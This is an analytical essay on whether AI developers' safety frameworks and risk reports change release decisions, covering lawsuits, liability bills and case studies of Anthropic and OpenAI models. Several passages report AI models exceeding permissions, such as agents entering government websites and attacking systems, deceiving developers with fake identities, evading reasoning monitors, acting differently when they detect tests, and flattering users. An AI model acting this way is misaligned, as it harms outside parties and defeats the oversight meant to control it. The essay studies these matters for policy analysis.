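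According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This allegation matters legally because it suggests that a precaution was available. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers added the allegation that, before Adam died, OpenAI loosened the rules on conversations about suicide in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

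OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company answered that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Metz reports.

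Most of the reported rulings in lawsuits against OpenAI have been about procedure. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The dispute was over whether the federal case overlapped too much with state court cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither judge decided whether OpenAI had been careless.

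The same month, another California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. This was an emergency order to protect the woman who had sued, and it did not decide her claims against the company.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against a different developer, went a little further. A mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product when considering the claims about its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company was at fault.

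Foreseeability is central to a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October 2026, the widow replied that free-speech law does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

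More cases are on the way. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted suits by eight state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week that October. These lawsuits mostly concern harm to individual users and the people around them, while safety frameworks and risk reports deal mainly with catastrophes. The cases may show how judges treat safety testing in general, but they will show less about whether a jury would accept a 186-page risk report as proof of reasonable care after a major cyberattack.

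### Existing protections and proposed safe harbours

Risk documents already give developers some legal protection. Good records help a developer use the good-faith exception if an attorney general accuses it of making a false statement. The developer can also offer the records as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, though a judge or jury may find them unconvincing.

None of the three state laws lets a developer avoid paying for injuries by showing that it followed its framework. All three state that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. An injured person cannot sue under these laws for a violation, but could still sue for negligence and try to use the violation as evidence. New York's law also preserves a developer's existing right to argue that someone else was responsible.

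Developers get some protection that does not depend on their documents. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that AI played a part, let alone which company's model the attackers used. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence against harms that would cost more than the company is worth.

Some legislators have proposed a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. In 2025, California senator Jerry McNerney put forward SB 813, under which the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over injury or property damage could have used its certificate as a defence. The bill was not part of SB 53, the law California enacted that year.

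This approach gives developers a strong reason to accept outside checks. Private certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature, and developers would know in advance what they had to do. However, if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers may compete for business by being lenient. People harmed by a certified model might also be unable to get compensation, even if the certifier missed an obvious fault.

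The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), proposed in February 2026, is more generous to developers. A developer would not be liable for certain disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol before release. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was only careless.

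OpenAI backed the bill. A company spokesperson argues in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that courts judging highly dangerous activities do not usually consider the company's state of mind, and that intention would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

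The text of the bill supports Weil's objection. A protocol would need only a high-level summary of the company's tests and safeguards, plus examples of what the company "may" do if a model crossed a threshold. A developer could therefore commit to very little in its protocol, follow the protocol and escape liability for a careless release. The review would then give the developer strong legal protection while having almost no effect on its decisions. SB 315, which Illinois enacted that July, contains no such protection from liability.

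SB 813 would at least have made legal protection depend on an outside certifier's approval, not on the developer's paperwork alone. Whether that improved release decisions would have depended on how often certifiers refused a certificate, and on whether developers then fixed the model or looked for a more lenient certifier.

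## What is the case that the documents mainly protect the developer, and how is it answered?

Critics of the industry think that developers' risk documents already give them much of the protection that SB 3444 would have written into law. Different critics supply different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers set their own capability thresholds.
2. They run and grade the tests that show whether a model has crossed one.
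3. They can change a rule when it would stop them from doing what they want.
4. Outsiders reward them for having a document more than for having a good one.
5. The documents will therefore drift towards protecting the developer.

If the first three premises are true, a developer can weaken its own reviews whenever it likes. Whether it will depends largely on the fourth premise, because the developer would have a reason to keep its reviews strong if outsiders rewarded good reviews and punished poor ones.

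### Who sets the thresholds?

Developers set their own thresholds, and even the new state laws leave the choice to them. Critics and defenders disagree about whether this makes the thresholds worse. *Scaling AI Safely*, by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse", but did not define a substantial increase. Safeguards cost money, so a company might interpret the phrase in its own favour.

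In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that AI could wipe out humanity, published a broader critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who speak for themselves and not for the institute, reviewed five frameworks written between 2023 and early 2025 and found that developers also choose which dangers to count. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. By that reasoning, a company has to do less about dangers it understands poorly. None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept, whereas NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

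Defenders reply that nobody else knows enough to set the thresholds. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, cites scholars who consider self-assessment the only realistic approach, because companies have so much more expertise and money than governments. The essay itself argues that this expertise is necessary but not sufficient, since firms lack independence and don't represent the people their products might harm. The Federation of American Scientists also warned that if thresholds are too exact, staff might follow checklists that soon go out of date instead of using their judgement.

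Developers have not always chosen thresholds that suit them. OpenAI published its current definition of a Critical cyber model in 2025 and had to apply it to GPT-6 Astra the following year. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have had little reason to write a definition its own model could meet so soon.

Independent experts could test the critics' claim by setting thresholds for the same dangers without knowing how close any company's models were to reaching them. The critics would be right if the companies' thresholds were consistently looser than the experts', especially for abilities that the companies' next models were about to reach.

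### Who grades the tests?

Collman and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 2023 framework let staff investigate an alarming test result further and overrule it, but included nothing that would prompt them to recheck a falsely reassuring one.

Such a rule can favour release even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company tests ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones, and the tests are wrong one time in ten. They flag nine of the dangerous models and one of the harmless ones. Staff re-examine those ten, correctly clearing the harmless one but mistakenly clearing one of the dangerous ones. They never re-examine the models that passed, which include the tenth dangerous one. The company therefore clears two dangerous models and holds back no harmless ones, so every remaining mistake favours release.

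OpenAI has since replaced that framework. Under the current one, its Safety Advisory Group can question a reassuring result if the test behind it was weak.

Companies can also lose bad news without meaning to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argued that the routines that make a firm efficient can filter out "the very information about risk and change" that regulators want. For instance, a summary for executives may leave out a tester's vague worry because no test score supports it.

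The usual answer is that outsiders already do some of the testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a range of external testers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That agreement is some evidence that a developer can reach the right conclusion when it assesses its own work. The evidence would be stronger if developers had less control over which outsiders review their work and what those outsiders see.

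Independent testers would provide better evidence if they re-examined a sample of released models with the same access as the company's staff. Letting companies grade their own tests would look fairly harmless if they overstated the danger about as often as they understated it, but not if nearly all their mistakes favored release.

### Can developers drop a rule that gets in their way?

The state laws allow developers to change their frameworks as long as they publish the change and their reasons. Collman and colleagues describe an early case. Anthropic's original policy promised that the company would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, which no other framework they reviewed did. Anthropic later removed that promise but kept the promise to pause at the time. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause as well.

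When one company changes its commitments, it can affect the others. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described a vicious cycle in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*: looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. This is a reasonable defence of some revisions, because rules written in 2023 for models that did not yet exist were bound to contain mistakes. A company that could never correct its rules would also probably write vaguer ones.

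A company fixing a bad rule and a company escaping a good one may give the same explanation for the change. Timing helps to distinguish them, since a revision is less suspicious if the company makes it before knowing whether its next model would break the old rule. It also matters whether the company tightens its rules about as often as it loosens them, and whether it replaces any safeguard it removes with something comparable.

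### Do outsiders reward quality?

The theory behind this premise dates from 1977, when two sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (*Institutionalized Organizations*), argued that organisations adopt many policies and departments, whether or not they work, because other people expect them. Firms put up No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the rule. Companies hire economists to produce forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The forecasts reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can defend themselves by using them to show that their "procedures were prudent".

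Meyer and Rowan called the result decoupling, a gap between the procedures an organisation displays and the work it does. General rules often fit particular cases badly, so an organisation would get less done if it enforced them strictly, and close inspection would reveal how often it departed from them. It therefore keeps the rules, lets staff work things out informally and avoids inspection. Outsiders such as accreditors, boards and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value because trusting an organisation is easier than checking it.

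Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where it is hard to judge what an organisation produces, as with an education, which nobody can inspect the way a customer can inspect a car. Customers quickly notice if an AI model writes bad software, but they can't see whether it has slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe. If Meyer and Rowan are right, decoupling should be more common in a developer's safety work than in its ordinary product testing.

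Courts can encourage this too. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American discrimination laws, which did not specify exactly what a fair employer must do. Employers created policies, complaint procedures and training, and judges came to treat these as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what it requires. Edelman and colleagues found that judges became more deferential to such measures over time in federal rulings from 1965 to 1999.

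Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, asked whether compliance programmes prevent wrongdoing. American law often reduces penalties for a company whose programme is "effective". A judge can easily check whether a company has a code of conduct and a training course, but can't easily tell whether they change anyone's behaviour, so a company can adopt both without making the programme effective. In harassment cases, some lower courts accepted a policy and a complaint procedure as proof of reasonable care, although the Supreme Court never ruled that a policy is enough by itself to protect an employer. Some employers escaped liability for repeated and severe harassment.

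Krawiec found only three large studies of the programmes recommended in federal sentencing guidelines, and none showed that they reduced law-breaking. In one, companies with more of the recommended measures had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety rules. The researchers suspected that some managers were using the programmes to hide their involvement. Alternatively, companies in repeated trouble may have added the programmes in response.

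These studies are more than twenty years old, and they concern employees and managers who break existing laws. Usually no law determines whether a developer should release a model. Krawiec also thought that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. Even sincere companies have to buy elaborate programmes, because they face harsher treatment without them. By the same reasoning, a 186-page risk report could come from a company that relies on it or from one that fears looking careless.

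Some outsiders do grade the quality of AI developers' work. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to three of the nine companies it assessed. *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists the three as xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and reports that the top company, Anthropic, earned only a C+. But a bad grade changes a company's behaviour only if someone acts on it. Mistral also disputed the grading, objecting in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises developers who let customers download a model and add their own safeguards.

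Investors may also reward caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November 2026, after Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The rise is weak evidence either way, because investors may have welcomed the extra safety work, but they bought the shares before anyone outside the company could see whether it had done that work.

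Comparing how customers, insurers, investors and judges treat companies with different frameworks would be more informative. They are rewarding quality if they treat a company with a detailed framework and sound tests better than one with a thin framework, but the critics are right about them if they penalise only companies with no framework at all.

### Will the documents drift towards defence?

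The documents could end up mainly protecting the developer without anyone planning it. The accounting scholar Michael Power gave one explanation in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). He distinguished the risks an organisation is supposed to manage from the "secondary" risks to the reputation of the people managing them. Secondary risk management means protecting oneself from blame. Experts who expect blame keep more records, add more disclaimers and become less willing to give a frank opinion.

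Suppose a tester thinks there is a 2% chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The tester could report that number or write that "our tests found no significant evidence of such help", and both statements may be true. The number would be more useful to an executive deciding whether to launch the model, but it would also be more useful to a lawyer suing the developer. This may be partly why Collman and colleagues found no such numbers in the frameworks they read.

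Power, Edelman, Krawiec, and Meyer and Rowan wrote about other kinds of organisation, but each account implies something outsiders could look for among AI developers.

| Theory | What it implies about AI developers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | Companies publish similar frameworks, behave differently in practice and avoid close inspection. | Companies give independent inspectors full access, and the inspectors find that practice matches the framework. |
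| Power | As lawsuits multiply, reports contain more disclaimers and fewer frank estimates. | Reports stay frank, or become franker, as the legal danger grows. |
| Edelman | Judges accept a framework as proof of care without asking whether it works. | A judge finds that a developer followed its framework but was still careless, because its tests could not have revealed the danger. |
| Krawiec | Developers with elaborate procedures have as many serious incidents as similar developers without them. | Incidents become rarer after developers adopt stronger procedures, and other changes do not explain the fall. |

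The record is mixed. Anthropic's admission that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors is hard to explain as secondary risk management, because it gave critics and lawyers something to use against the company. Nolan reports that Amodei has also called for laws that would require independent audits and place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies that depend on decoupling should oppose such laws, though calling for inspection is much easier than undergoing it. Edelman's prediction remains untested, because no judge has yet ruled on whether following a safety framework amounts to reasonable care.

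Supporters of the drift argument should be careful with such evidence, because Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations to make elaborate displays of good faith. A critic could therefore dismiss a vague report as boilerplate and a candid one as a display, and nothing a company published would count in its favour. Only evidence about what the company does can show whether the critic is right.

Decoupling can also hide good work. Meyer and Rowan observed that committed staff often make things run properly in ways the official procedures don't describe. They wrote that the confidence on display is "in no way fraudulent", and took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. A developer's engineers might fix a dangerous fault after an informal conversation, months before anyone writes the risk report. The report would then have changed nothing, but it would be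 wrong to conclude that the company had ignored the danger.

Drift is most likely if the people who can punish a developer check only whether it has the right documents. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death creates some pressure against drift, because his parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI's tests were too easy. If courts accept such arguments, a weak review will protect a developer less than a strong one, so even a company that cares only about its legal position will have a reason to improve its tests.

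### Three charges that critics run together

People who call these documents a sham may mean very different things:

- **Bad faith.** Managers have already decided to launch and order a report to justify it.
- **Honest work that changes nothing.** Staff test the model carefully and report what they find, but the executives would launch whatever the report said.
- **Honest work that is too weak for the risk.** The company would stop if its review found a serious danger, but the tests miss important dangers or the company accepts too much risk.

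Only two criticisms concern what the documents do: that developers write them in bad faith, and that developers write them honestly but they have no effect. A weak review can still determine a company's decisions, since the company may follow it every time and still release something dangerous. The exception is a review whose tests no model could fail, because it could never block a release.

Collman and colleagues mostly argue that the documents are weak. They say developers list the dangers they can foresee and then treat the list as complete, without estimating the total risk. They also think an honest estimate would frighten investors and lawmakers, which gives companies a reason to avoid making one. But they admit they can only guess how much of the problem comes from honest mistakes, motivated reasoning or "cynical craft". They believe that superintelligent AI built with today's knowledge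 would most likely end in disaster, so hardly any framework short of stopping would satisfy them. However, their complaint about the missing risk estimate does not depend on that belief.

The Center for AI Safety organised a more accusing document, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and released it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, which the company has called dangerous. They also say it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The center's announcement cited the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Not a safe AI company*. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a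 week.

The complaint about branding comes closest to a charge of bad faith. The weakened pledges are better evidence that Anthropic can change its rules than that it wrote them insincerely, and "quietly" is a doubtful description of a rewrite the company announced. The complaint about racing is about Anthropic's whole strategy, and it could be true even if every risk report changed a decision.

The signatories range from people who want to stop AI development to people who want to speed it up, so they probably don't all have the same charge in mind. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement a few months after the institute gave Anthropic its highest grade. The two are consistent if he thinks even the best developer is not good enough, which is a charge of weakness.

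In October, Amodei had answered similar criticism from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. Calvin had complained about the dropped commitments. He also considered Anthropic's statutory framework weaker than its voluntary policy, and said the framework put no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. Amodei argued that a careful company at the front of the field can raise standards for everyone, and listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including strict biological safeguards and its backing for SB 53. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had these downsides, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

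Sacrifices are good evidence against bad faith but weaker evidence that the documents matter, because a company can make a sacrifice for reasons unrelated to its risk reports. The same is true of the delay that Amodei announced twelve days after the statement. He described it as a precaution and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. But Anthropic also said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. That decision will depend on what its staff find, so it could be a better test of whether findings change what the company does.

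## Have risk reviews changed decisions about AI models?

Several decisions since 2025 show what developers did after a risk review, sometimes one with worrying findings. For each decision, it is useful to know what the review found, whether a published rule applied, what the developer did and what it gave up by doing so. A published rule shows that the developer had said beforehand how it would respond. What the developer gave up matters because a company might take a precaution that requires little sacrifice whatever its tests showed.

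### Restraint that a written rule required

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had never released a model under ASL-3 when its staff tested Claude Opus 4 that spring. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, which was enough under its policy to require the safeguards.

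Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. The standard required safeguards that could withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which left much to interpretation. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and putting significant obstacles in place. It expected attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, in which case a filter could help a lot even if it missed an occasional request. Anthropic added filters that check questions and answers, and made the model harder to steal.

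On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without ASL-3. Sonnet 4 had gone through similar tests and given less help with weapons. Anthropic therefore took different actions on different findings at the same time, which is close to the comparison that defines the decision function. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had warned three months earlier that its next model might need ASL-3, and it may have planned to protect its strongest model whatever the final tests showed. In that case, the policy would still have changed what its engineers built during those months.

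The filters were a modest burden. Anthropic had to build them and pay to run them, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions about biology, but the company announced no delay. Earlier, Anthropic had released another model slightly late because staff feared it had reached ASL-3 and spent almost a week checking before deciding that it had not. Amodei later called even this short delay painful.

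OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra led the company to pause some work on the model from 7 August 2026, before the rating was final. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI also paused training, but only partly because of the rating. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in covered reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff tested safeguards on a smaller scale. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some small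 experimental runs on hold.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training because of the break-in and tightened internal security further because of Astra's abilities. OpenAI's August statement, however, gives the break-in, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's research as joint reasons for slowing down. An outsider therefore cannot tell how long OpenAI would have delayed the large run if tests had found Astra harmless.

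The rating's effect on monitoring is easier to isolate. After the break-in, OpenAI began to require automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI extended this requirement to all of Astra's tool use. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

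OpenAI's framework let the company release a model rated Critical once it judged its safeguards sufficient, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as a level at which models are unsafe. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after it first warned of the risk. The framework's promise to halt development may never have had much effect, because OpenAI had already written and applied the new controls by the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

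The rating still shaped the release. OpenAI initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for testers. It also warned customers that its monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, which is not something a company usually wants to say about a new product.

It is less clear whether the safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI relied partly on monitors that read Astra's written reasoning, but it disclosed that the model could sometimes evade them when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was unlikely to try this unprompted. In simulations based on the task behind the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

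Outside testers later found worse behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report that the UK's AI Security Institute released on 28 September. In the institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real. OpenAI's tests and the institute's differed, so both results could be correct. But the institute's results suggest that OpenAI may have acted on its review and still underestimated the risk.

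### Restraint that no published threshold required

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it decided against a public release of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision.

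The finding clearly influenced who got the model. It is harder to judge how much this cost Anthropic, which gave up sales to the public and offered its partners free use worth up to $100 million. The model was very expensive to run, which would have limited public sales anyway. Announcing that a model is too capable to release is also good advertising, and some of the partners were large companies that might become bigger customers.

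In July 2026, OpenAI reversed a decision to allow limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw new kinds of failure once internal use began, which the review's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The mistake was much easier to correct than it would have been after a public launch, because only OpenAI's own staff were using the model.

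OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that September is a better example of a review stopping a release. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson reports that it scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

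It is debatable whether a published rule applied. Jain referred to OpenAI's own bar, not to a capability threshold. Earlier that month, OpenAI had written that models with Astra's cyber abilities need "a very high standard for alignment", and GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as capable. But OpenAI had not published a score that would count as failing, so it could have released the model without visibly breaking a promise. The cancellation is therefore better evidence about the people who made the decision than about what they would do next time.

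The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected cynics to call it a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had begun to react badly to talk of dangerous models. The loss was limited because OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same underlying model. OpenAI also had other reasons to look careful. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump.

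News reports gave conflicting accounts of Anthropic's delay that November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay to a release and new limits on employees' use of the model.

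The differences arose because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several decisions in one essay:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this passage in full.
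- It paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, because it had found that its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. Johnson quotes this passage and the one on internal use.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The paused releases are the clearest case of a finding changing a decision. Anthropic checked its filters, judged them too weak for more capable models and held the models back. The delay to pretraining is a less clear case, because it came from the company's judgement of its own readiness and not from a test of the new model, which did not exist yet. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time.

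No published rule seems to have required the delay. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". Amodei also had a political purpose, since the essay proposes new laws and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps partly as a demonstration that the company believed in the principles behind them. A company could delay training for that reason even if its reviews had found nothing wrong.

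Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. Nolan reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing its schedule from before the delay.

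### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer overruling a warning. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but its scored tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the scores and the trial, and released the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger or rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

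No published rule applied, because the Preparedness Framework dealt with catastrophes and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The warning was also vague, which made it easy to outweigh with numbers. Delaying the update would have done little harm, since users already had a working version. OpenAI later called its decision wrong and promised that such problems could block a launch even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score. Seventeen months later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. OpenAI may have learned from the earlier mistake, but the cases differ because GPT-6.1 Astra failed scored tests and the stakes were higher.

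That month, before the GPT-4o update, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported accusations that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards under competitive pressure to release models quickly.

In other cases, the developer released a model before publishing a full safety report, or never published one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card in late August.

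Google and OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but the promise covered only models more powerful than those already available. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 fell outside the promise. It was harder for Google to argue this about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most intelligent model. xAI had not made that promise, but it had joined the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to be open about how they managed risk.

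A company may have reviewed a model's risks even if it published no report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. If so, the tests might have influenced the release even though the public could not see them. But when a report comes out after launch, outsiders cannot use it to object beforehand, and its writers are defending a choice the company has already made. Under California's law, a large developer that released a model before publishing its report, as xAI did, would now risk a penalty.

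### Which decisions does the public hear about?

The cases above are not a representative sample of release decisions. A developer that delays a model for safety has good reasons to announce it. Customers may trust the company more, regulators may treat it more leniently, and lawyers can later cite the delay as evidence of care. Developers also have strong reasons not to disclose when they overrule their own testers.

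Suppose a developer's reviews produce 40 serious warnings over several years. It heeds 10 of them and announces 8 of those decisions. It overrules the other 30, and 3 of these become public. Outsiders then know of 11 warnings, and the developer heeded 8 of them, or 73%. It actually heeded only 25%. In general:

apparent share heeded = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + (1 − h) × q)

Here h is the true share of warnings that the developer heeds, p is the chance that the public learns of a heeded warning, and q is the chance that the public learns of an overruled one. If p equals q, the apparent share equals h. In the example, p is 0.8 and q is 0.1. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual values.

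The example is invented, but developers have withheld some bad news. A few days after OpenAI published its account of Astra's safeguards, Fortune reported that another group of the company's AI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed this. Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. These were incidents rather than overruled warnings, but a company that can keep quiet about an event that affected outsiders can more easily keep quiet about an argument between its own staff.

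Overruled warnings are most likely to become public when the harm is quick and obvious. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, which forced OpenAI to explain how it had approved the update. If a developer ignored a warning that a model slightly raised the chance of a biological attack, an attack might not happen for years, and investigators might never connect it to the model. The public record is therefore least complete for the risks that safety frameworks are supposed to address.

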